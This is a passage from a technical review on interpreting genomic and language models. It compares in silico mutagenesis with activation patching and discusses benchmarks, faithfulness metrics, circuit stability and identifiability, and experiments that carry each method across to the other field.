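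The choice of readout probably matters too. The study scored each variant by its largest RNA effect across about 400 tracks, whereas Avsec and colleagues obtained their correlation of 0.57 from accessibility in a matching cell type. Karollus and colleagues had found the same difference between readouts in Enformer. Its expression predictions correlated with measurements at 0.30 in one promoter and 0.64 in another, but at only 0.1 when they pooled the two, while its accessibility predictions had a much more consistent scale. The July result is good evidence against applying one threshold to AlphaGenome's RNA scores across the genome, but weaker evidence about what the model has learned.

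*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* reports a similar result for 166 variants. When a variant that changed reporter activity was paired with one that did not, AlphaGenome's RNA scores put the two in the right order 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. This study, too, compared RNA predictions with a reporter assay.

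Whether the predictions match measurements well enough depends on how they are used, as one variant in the July study shows. The mutation C228T, in the promoter of the gene *TERT*, is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. It had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in that promoter. AlphaGenome correctly predicted an increase but ranked the mutation 14th, which the study describes as a demotion. A laboratory would have found C228T by testing the model's top 20 candidates, but not by testing only the first.

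### Predictions that experiments confirmed

Some models match measurements much more closely. Kathail and colleagues report that Saluki, a model of how long RNA molecules last, predicted the effects of mutations on RNA stability about as accurately as the agreement between repeated experiments allows. Models are also good at predicting which variants near splice sites disrupt splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA. For example, one person in a large tissue study had a four-base deletion that made cells leave out an exon of the gene *DLG1*. AlphaGenome predicted the missing exon, the new junction that bypasses it and the loss of RNA from that stretch.

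Researchers have also used sequence models to choose which mutations to study in people with autism or congenital heart disease, focusing on mutations that neither parent carries. Experiments confirmed the predicted effects of some of these mutations. ISM also found the MYB motif near *TAL1*, which was already known from laboratory work.

These cases show that a model can lead researchers to real biology, but we can't estimate from them how often it does, because papers usually present a few examples and seldom mention the maps that made no sense.

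### How researchers check their maps

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how common this practice is. They searched the abstracts of papers published between 2010 and 2025 for terms related to interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers. They then used a language model to extract from each full text which interpretation methods were used and how the results were checked. One of the researchers checked the model's entries for 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

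Of the papers, 86% used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, meaning someone looked at the map and judged whether it made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to validate the interpretations. Most presented one to three successful examples and did not say whether others had failed.

The survey covered proteins and measurements of gene activity as well as DNA models. It may also have missed many ISM studies, since "mutagenesis" was not among the search terms. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for ISM, but the search terms alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between how many studies look at maps and how many test them.

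### An audit of five methods

To test what this practice can hide, Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned three DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to predict whether each of five transcription factors binds a sequence. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with clear motifs, SP1 and TBP because they bind in GC-rich and AT-rich regions, respectively, and GATA1 because its motif is only about six letters long.

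They explained the predictions with ISM and four other methods. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients trace a prediction back to the input letters. LIME fits a simple model to predictions for altered copies of a sequence. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing the letter at one position affects the model's predictions of the letters at other positions.

The methods agreed poorly. Averaged over models and proteins, the highest rank correlation between two methods was 0.373 (ISM and LIME), and the lowest was −0.021 (integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian). Low values are partly expected because most letters in a sequence hardly affect the prediction, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, yet a rank correlation weights them as heavily as the letters in the motif. Unlike the other methods, the categorical Jacobian measures how positions depend on each other, so its disagreement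 with ISM doesn't mean that either is wrong.

Agreement was better on the 20 most important positions. The pair that agreed most, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Jaccard similarity is the number of positions both methods chose divided by the number at least one chose. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, nearly two-thirds of each list, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

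Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing letters with N, starting with those that a method scored as most important, and recording how fast the predicted probability of binding fell. For CTCF in NTv3, it fell fastest with the ISM ranking. Across the proteins, integrated gradients usually did best. For SP1 and TBP, the probability hardly fell with any method, which they take as a sign that no method found the features behind the prediction.

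Other explanations are possible. This test uses blanks, so it partly measures how each model responds to N. Also, if a model predicts SP1 binding from the share of G and C over the whole sequence, no short list of letters is responsible for the prediction, so even a perfect ranking would produce a slow fall.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues compared the maps with UniBind, a database of binding sites supported by experiments. For each sequence with a known site, they took the stretch of the same length as the site with the highest total importance and calculated how much of the site it covered. The table gives the results for NTv3. The share of sequences with a known site is calculated from their reported counts and includes the unbound sequences they used as negative examples.

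| Protein | Sequences with a known site | Accuracy of NTv3 | Typical overlap with the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CTCF** | 41% | 0.950 | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| **GATA1** | 35% | 0.941 | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| **MAX** | 26% | 0.885 | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| **SP1** | 11% | 0.872 | Near zero |
| **TBP** | 5% | 0.853 | Near zero |

For CTCF, all five methods, including ISM, recovered much of the known site in most sequences, and in many the overlap was nearly perfect. This is far better evidence than a few chosen examples, because it covers every test sequence with a known site. MAX was also expected to be easy, so its low overlap is a more serious failure than that of SP1 or TBP.

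### When a map misses a known site

A map that misses a known binding site may still describe the model accurately, because the model may not use that site. Zhou and colleagues suspect that base composition confounds the explanations for SP1 and TBP. If the models rely on base composition, the interpretation methods have not failed.

The first column of the table supports this reading. Few of the SP1 and TBP sequences contain a known site, so a model could gain less accuracy by learning the motif and more by learning other differences between bound and unbound DNA. These two proteins also have the lowest overlap. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are only five proteins and the database may be missing many real sites.

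There is also direct evidence that DNA models can rely on composition. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested five DNA language models on bacterial promoters, where certain helper motifs work only in particular positions. The models scored correctly arranged helper motifs no higher than scrambled ones. In the three models with reported correlations, the score rose with the share of A and T in the sequence, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. One of them was HyenaDNA, which Zhou and colleagues also used. However, Cheng and Zhang measured the probability the models assigned to each sequence, so the result may not carry over to predictions of binding after fine-tuning.

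ISM itself can also miss real sites when a sequence contains several copies of the SP1 motif, because the copies can hide each other's effects. The overlap score also gives no credit to a method that highlights a different but equally real site.

Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the whole known site, and then every copy of the motif, with several kinds of sequence. If the prediction never changes, the model probably does not depend on the motif in that sequence. If the prediction changes only when every copy is replaced, the model uses the motif and the single-letter scan missed it. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, so their audit does not show how many sites were missed because of the models and how many because of ISM.

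### Recommended controls and objections

Zhou and colleagues propose controls in three tiers, according to how much work they take. They regard the first tier as mandatory for any study that interprets a genomic model:

- Use at least three interpretation methods of different types and report how far they agree.
- Compare the importance scores with random scores, and run the same methods on shuffled sequences.
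- Decide how to measure success before looking at the maps.
- Report results for all test sequences, and explain how any illustrated examples were chosen.

The second tier requires more computation. Researchers should check that masking the important letters changes the prediction more than masking random ones, and that keeping only the important letters preserves it. They should also repeat the evaluation for confident and uncertain predictions, for GC-rich and AT-rich DNA, and for different kinds of element.

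The third tier is laboratory work, in which Zhou and colleagues want researchers to test sites chosen at random from the whole range of importance scores, register the choice in advance and publish every result. The sample should include known functional elements that the method scored as unimportant, because researchers who test only high-scoring sites cannot find what the method misses.

They also advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random scores. The comparison with random scores is sensible, but their own results count against treating disagreement as a reason to stop. Rank correlations were low for all five proteins, including CTCF, for which every method recovered the known sites reasonably well. A strict rule based on those correlations could have excluded some of the best maps in the audit. Agreement can also mislead, because methods applied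 to the same model will all reflect that model's mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues argue that neither mathematical guarantees nor a biologist's judgment can replace this extra work. Some methods guarantee, for instance, that the importance scores add up to the change in the prediction, but this does not ensure that the scores identify real binding sites. A biologist inspecting the maps can also be misled, because people tend to notice the maps that fit their expectations, and a highlighted region close to a binding site can look right when it is not.

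High accuracy on test data does not show that a model has learned what causes binding, because it can predict well from GC content or other features that merely accompany binding. General benchmarks for interpretation methods, many of them built on images or tabular data, lack features of DNA such as short motifs that work in combination over long distances.

Zhou and colleagues accept that laboratory experiments often provide the strongest evidence, but a typical study can test only a handful of predictions. If researchers choose the most promising ones, successes among those provide little evidence about the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend computational checks first, to avoid spending laboratory time on unreliable maps, and then experiments on a representative sample of predictions.

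## What can activation patching results be checked against?

A laboratory experiment can check a prediction about DNA, but not a claim such as "these 26 attention heads carry out the IOI task", which is only about the model. Researchers instead test the method on models built with a known mechanism, compare results with circuits that people mapped by hand, or see whether a result predicts the outcome of a new experiment. They also repeat the search under changed conditions, but a repeatable result can still describe the mechanism wrongly.

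### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model on the task, complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The whole model is trivially faithful and complete, so these two standards are of little use without minimality.

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. *MIB* defines the score as

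$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of misleading sentence, probably because the circuit left out many features that push the model's output in the opposite direction.

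Whether a high score like this is good depends on the aim, so *MIB* uses two measures. Both follow faithfulness as the circuit grows from almost nothing to the whole model, with $k$ as the share of connections kept:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The first measure scores circuits on how well they do the task, and higher is better. The second measures how far their behaviour is from the model's own, so 0 is best and a faithfulness of 1.5 is as bad as 0.5. *MIB* presents both as also capturing minimality, since a method scores well if its small circuits are faithful. In practice they capture it only weakly, because circuits with 5% of the connections or fewer make up a twentieth of the range of $k$.

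A test of completeness removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, then checks whether the two still behave alike. Suppose a circuit for IOI includes the name mover heads but not their backups. It may be faithful while the name movers are intact. When they are removed, the whole model can still do the task using the backups, but the circuit fails because it is incomplete.

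Heimersheim and Nanda note that most circuit studies don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. They also distinguish exploring a circuit from confirming one. Pairs of prompts with one narrow difference are best for finding out what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, a researcher should use prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers, corrupt all the components outside the circuit, and check that the model still shows the behaviour. This test is stricter, but it also relies on patching.

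### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can avoid this circularity by building the mechanism first. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can then run a circuit-finding method on that transformer and check whether it finds the parts the program uses.

However, compiled transformers don't closely resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions. They also have few interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect in 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them it was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

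The compiler gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs. Changes to two variables can interact only if a later step combines those variables, for example by comparing two counts. Noising and denoising results therefore usually agree on compiled models. A method could thus find every circuit in these models and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

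Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic test models for *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. To train each model, the researchers matched each step of the known algorithm to a component of the transformer and patched both. If swapping a step's value changed the algorithm's answer, swapping the matching component had to change the transformer's answer in the same way.

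This rule doesn't cover components that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so a transformer that is supposed to compute $3x + 2$ could do part of the calculation in one of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever patching such a component changes the output. They trained their 16 main models until both rules held on all the validation data.

The intended circuit, which serves as the known answer, is still not perfectly certain. Replacing the activation of a component outside that circuit with its mean had no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues concede that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate, though zero is also an unreliable replacement value.

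Gupta and colleagues then compared several search methods. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. But the gradients in these models are unusually small, possibly because of the very strict training, so the benchmark may have put EAP at a disadvantage. This weakens their argument that a method that fails on such simple models will fail on the largest ones.

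These transformers are tiny, and each performs a single task. The figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues cover only the compiled versions, so they do not show how much interaction the retrained ones have. Success on either kind of model is evidence that a method can find a mechanism, but not that any particular circuit in GPT-2 is right.

### The IOI circuit as an answer key

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the closest thing researchers have to a known correct answer in a model that nobody designed to contain a particular mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trust it mainly because Kevin Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand, ablated groups of heads as well as single ones, and described what each group does and at which tokens. GPT-2 small happens to divide the IOI task among groups of heads with distinct functions, and researchers can't assume that other models do the same.

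Gupta and colleagues object that the IOI circuit is not ground truth, since it does not fully reproduce the model's behaviour. The knockout results described earlier support this objection, because they show that heads outside the circuit also affect the answer. When the result of an automatic search differs from the IOI circuit, either could be wrong. A match is only moderately reassuring, because the original researchers also found the circuit by patching, and a new method may miss the same components.

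### Scores on a shared benchmark

Before *MIB*, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* provides a shared set of prompts, each paired with a fixed corrupted version. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The final IOI test uses names and objects absent from the public data, so a circuit that works only for the public names would score badly.

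The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, measured on a separate transformer trained for the benchmark to contain a known IOI circuit.

| Method | IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD (0 is best) | IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random scores** | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
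| **Exact patching of each connection** | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| **EAP** | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| **EAP with gradients averaged between the two inputs** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| **Learned mask over all connections** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| **Information flow routes (no interventions)** | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small, but it did much worse than its approximation on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, which *MIB* suggests hurt its results. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss interactions between them.

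The last row shows that the two kinds of score can conflict. Information flow routes, a method based on similarity between one component's output and another's input, ranked the known connections well, but its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour badly.

Circuits also scored better when the search used activations from corrupted prompts than when it used mean activations. *MIB* describes this as expected, because the evaluation also uses corrupted prompts. A good score therefore shows that a circuit performs well under one kind of patching, but it might not perform well under another.

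*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts. Both did well overall, but not in every test. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the second team's distance score was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary EAP.

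*MIB* also tests more specific claims about what an activation represents. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 into the tens column. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If a researcher has found the activations that hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches that give exactly the predicted answer.

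Distributed alignment search (DAS) reached 65% for the carry in the best layer of Llama-3.1. On the easier science questions, it reached 99% for the variable that holds the answer. Either the model often adds without a separate carry, or it has one that DAS did not find.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

A claim about a mechanism gains support if it predicts the outcome of a different experiment. Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit to change a fact in a model. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction separately for each fact.

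The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, it ran causal tracing, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returned. It then used the editing method ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

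The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a prompt with a noised subject, the same kind of prompt that tracing uses.

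Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They find this puzzling because swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Their other explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but editing requires knowing which weights to change. Makelov and colleagues later added that an edit can work through a direction the model hardly uses, as described above.

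Causal tracing is still a valid measurement of activations under these explanations. But ROME worked in nearly every layer, so a successful edit in the predicted layer is weak evidence for a tracing result unless edits in other layers fail.

A more recent test of prediction used ablation instead of weight edits. Li and colleagues selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of repeated symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. They gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

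The selected heads therefore matter for sentences that played no part in the selection. But they might help to produce the yes or no answer that both tasks require, rather than weigh evidence. The heads also transferred unevenly between symbol orders. When Li and colleagues patched heads chosen for one order into prompts with another, the match with the expected effect ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model unpatched.

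### Do the same circuits come back?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how a researcher tests it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that every test involves, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to patch whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Even the description of the IOI circuit specifies connections, while the original test ablated whole heads.

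Two tests that sound equivalent can give the same circuit different scores. A researcher could run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, or run the clean prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit. The circuit may do better in the first test because clean information can leave it through outside connections and reach other useful heads. In the second test, clean information can travel only through the circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit.

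In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the circuits themselves change with the choice of prompts. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on three tasks (IOI, comparing years, and subject–verb agreement). To imitate chance variation in the prompts, they made 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new prompts for the same tasks.

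| What changed | Average overlap between circuits (Jaccard) | Answers that differ from the whole model's |
|---|---|---|
| **Resampled prompts** | 0.561 | 44% |
| **Fresh prompts** | 0.790 | 30% |
| **Paraphrased prompts** | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The last row leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it is not fully comparable with the others.

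Changing the search method had a larger effect. For the task of comparing years in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. Each circuit gave a different answer from the whole model on about 20% of prompts, but the two shared only three connections (a reported overlap of 0.086). The overlaps on IOI were equally low but are less informative. Those circuits had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the whole model on about 70% of prompts, so there is little reason to expect them to share connections.

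Some of the variation comes from the model, not the method. When Méloux and colleagues patched connections exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. The variation under exact patching is not an error, since a head may really have a larger effect on some prompts than on others. Averaging over 100 independent prompts also reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of 5% of the mean. Much of the instability therefore probably arises later, when the search keeps some connections and drops others with similar scores.

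Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. This would reveal results that depend on the particular sample. It cannot show that a stable circuit is correct, because a search that misses the backup heads in every sample can still return a stable circuit.

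### Can several explanations fit the same network?

Instability may shrink with more data or better estimates. A deeper problem is that several explanations may pass every test even with unlimited data, which would make the mechanism unidentifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

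Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units represent. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that responded to patching exactly as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to units. Widening the hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but did not generally bring it down to one.

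Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that a pragmatist can accept multiple explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

Someone who wants to find the actual mechanism can apply stricter tests instead. Méloux and colleagues propose that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. This would count against many of the 85 circuits, since reproducing the output does not show that the full network relies on the same units. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Large language models may not have the same problems, because they have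 to do far more with their units, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this has to show why.

Researchers use a function to match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can match any algorithm if this function can be arbitrarily complex. For example, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough function can sort those activations by any variable the researcher chooses, whether or not the network computes it.

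The usual defence is to allow only linear matches, as DAS does. Linear matches can fail, as the 65% score for the carry shows, so a successful one is informative. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not require linearity. The restriction rests on a separate assumption that models store features as directions. Without that assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a match may be.

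Arad and colleagues report large gains in the benchmark's 2025 competition for methods that used non-linear functions to find variables. Those methods may have found features that linear ones miss, or the functions may have done some of the computation. Running the same search on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did for single directions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

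## What happens when each method is used in the other field?

The usual comparison between in silico mutagenesis and activation patching changes two things at once: where the edit goes and what the model was trained on. When the two methods fail differently, either could be the reason. Experiments that cross the fields help to separate these explanations:

| | Edit to the input | Edit inside the model |
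|---|---|---|
| **Biological model** | In silico mutagenesis | Patching or ablating heads, weights and features |
| **Language model** | Swapping, masking or deleting words | Activation patching |

A literature search found no study that ran both a full ISM scan and activation patching on the same model. Several studies come close, mostly using DNA language models, which predict DNA letters rather than activity.

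### Masks and patches in one DNA model

In the nearest case, *BEND 2.0*, Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) edited both the input and the activations of NTv3. This model was first trained to predict masked letters, then trained further to predict measured activity. The further training seemed to make it worse at the first task. With one letter masked in a 1,200-base sequence, the larger version of NTv3 predicted the right letter 29% of the time, down from 55%. Oddly, masking another 12% of the sequence reduced the loss from 2.199 bits to 1.375, although the model had less information. An even guess among the four letters would give a loss of 2 bits.

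Replacing letters in the input with other bases instead of masks gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from the mask symbols and not from removing the original letters. It also depended on how the masks were arranged, since masks scattered over distant positions lowered the loss to 1.794, while the same number in compact blocks, at the same average distance, left it at 2.167.

Patching then showed where in the model the masks had their effect. NTv3 predicts each letter from the output of its transformer layers and from a second set of features that bypass them. Bjerregaard and colleagues took the transformer output from a run with extra masks and put it into a run with only the target masked. This lowered the loss by 0.812 bits, almost as much as the 0.821 bits from adding the masks themselves. Patching the bypass features instead made no clear difference. Editing the input could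 not have separated the two routes, because every edit affects both.

Another experiment used the transformer output from unrelated DNA. Adding masks to that DNA still lowered the loss on the original sequence by 0.246 bits, so part of the benefit was unrelated to the original sequence. A final experiment averaged the change in activations caused by extra masks and added this fixed vector at every position. Accuracy rose from 29% to 56% with no extra masks or changes to the weights. Reversing the vector or using a random one of the same size had little effect.

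Bjerregaard and colleagues suggest that masks may signal which task the model should perform, since it was trained to fill in letters using masked or altered DNA and to predict activity using clean DNA. If so, someone who used masks as blanks, for example to delete a motif, would measure the effect of switching tasks together with the effect of losing the motif.

### Patching after destroying a motif

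*MINTS*, a small open-source project, applies standard activation patching to DNABERT-2, a DNA language model with 144 attention heads. The clean input is a promoter that contains the TATA box TATAAA, and the corrupted input has GCGCGC in its place. *MINTS* restores the clean activation of one head at a time and measures the effect with a linear probe for TATA-box promoters.

Across 327 pairs of sequences, the best head restored 1.40 times the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The project's documentation treats this result with caution and lists off-distribution activations among the possible causes. The average over all 144 heads was 0.16, so their separate effects add up to about 23 times the difference.

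The corrupted input is another problem. Replacing TATAAA with GCGCGC destroys the motif but also adds six G or C letters to a 300-base sequence. GC content alone identifies these promoters almost as well as the probe does. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen promoter scores above a randomly chosen non-promoter, was 0.896 for GC content and 0.914 for the probe. A head that restores the probe's reading may therefore be responding to GC content rather than the motif. Shuffling the motif's letters would have avoided this by keeping GC content constant.

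In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) found the same confound in sparse autoencoder features. Simply matching the features to known motifs produced hundreds of false matches, caused by GC content and repetitive DNA. Ali then compared only sequences of matched composition and ablated individual features in DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer, an older relative of NTv3. In each model, 7 to 14 of the 15 features tested for each of three transcription factors had a causal effect. Features chosen at random or with scrambled binding labels had no detectable effect.

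Many internal edits in DNA models ablate or amplify a feature rather than swap activations between two sequences. In models of how cells package DNA, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* reports that amplifying chosen features closed 11.2% of a gap in the predictions, 4.5 times as much as random features did. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* describes controlling features of the Evo models to generate particular DNA sequences. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* matches features in Borzoi to motifs. Nagai and colleagues recommend perturbation experiments to test whether a model uses such features.

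### Do the heads that match biology matter?

Single-cell models take in the activity of thousands of genes in one cell instead of a DNA sequence. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines two of them, scGPT and Geneformer. Both are transformers, and researchers have used their attention weights to map which genes regulate which others.

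For the ablation experiment, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their weights matched a database of known regulators and their targets, then zeroed some of the heads and scored how well the model still identified the genes that respond when experimenters silence a given gene.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.704 |
| **5 best matched to known regulation** | 0.704 |
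| **10 best matched** | 0.704 |
| **20 best matched** | 0.703 |
| **50 best matched** | 0.701 |
| **20 at random** | 0.697 |

Only the drop from removing random heads was statistically significant, though it was small. Finding no effect from an ablation means little if the edit barely changed the model's output, so Kendiukhov also measured how far each edit moved the logits. Removing the matched heads moved them 23 times as much as removing random heads did. The edit therefore did change the output, and Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread redundantly across the network.

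The order of the layers may explain the result better. The score comes from the attention weights between genes, not from the model's output, and its starting value of 0.704 equals the one Kendiukhov reports for the weights in layer 13. Those weights cannot depend on later layers. If the score was computed from layer 13, edits to heads in later layers could change the logits a great deal without changing the score.

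The other ablations fit this explanation. Removing all the heads in layer 14 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, but removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Signals of known regulation are strongest in Geneformer's late layers, so many of the matched heads are probably there. By contrast, about 14 of 20 random heads would be before layer 13. The check on the logits shows that the edits affected the output, but not that they could have affected the readout.

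The ablations are therefore weak evidence that Geneformer does not rely on these heads. There is stronger, separate evidence that the attention weights add nothing useful when predicting which genes respond. How much a gene's activity varies between cells predicts the responding genes with an AUROC of 0.881, without any neural network. Adding attention weights to three such simple measures lowered the AUROC by 0.0004.

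*Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* reports the opposite pattern for DNABERT, Nucleotide Transformer and scGPT. Heads strongly associated with biological features mattered more for performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. This comparison is better controlled than Kendiukhov's because it compares heads at the same depth, although the models and tasks also differ between the two studies.

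An unnatural input can also spoil an internal edit. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes ablating features in the single-cell models Geneformer and scGPT, then comparing the effect on genes that fit a feature's label with the effect on other genes. The median ratio was 2.36 in Geneformer but 0.98 in scGPT, which means no specificity. The likely reason is that scGPT received the value 1 for every gene, a pattern found in no real cell, because the original activity levels were no longer available.

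### Single effects that do not add up

Kendiukhov also tested whether the effects of single components add up to the total effect. The residual is

$$R = \mathrm{TE} - \sum_i \hat m_i,$$

where TE is the total effect and $\hat m_i$ is the estimated effect of patching component $i$ alone. To allow for noise, Kendiukhov subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the size of $R$ and counts anything left over as a lower bound on non-additivity. If the total effect is 1, the single effects sum to 1.9 and the standard error is 0.1, the lower bound is 0.9 − 0.196, or about 0.70.

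The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, whereas noise alone would produce about one such pair. The median bound was 0.725 of the total effect, so the gap was nearly as large as the effect the components were supposed to explain.

A gap of this size can arise even in a linear network. Suppose one component passes its value unchanged to a second, which passes it to the output. Patching either one alone has the full effect, so the single effects sum to twice the total effect, and the gap is 100% of the total. Noising and denoising would give matching results for each component. Some of the 0.725 may come from one component feeding another in this way.

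Whatever its source, the gap makes rankings less secure. Kendiukhov measures this with ranking certificates. A pair of components receives a certificate if the difference between their scores is too large for the assumed bias from non-additivity to reverse their order. On average, 6.7% of pairs qualified, and only 0.3% did when the assumed bias was tripled. The certificates are based on a worst case, so an uncertified ranking may still be correct.

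Kendiukhov did not test language models, so these figures don't show how severe the problem is in them. In simulated data, Shapley values recovered the true ranking better than single effects did, with correlations of 0.789 and 0.412 respectively. But Kendiukhov acknowledges that the simulation was built on the same theory as the method.

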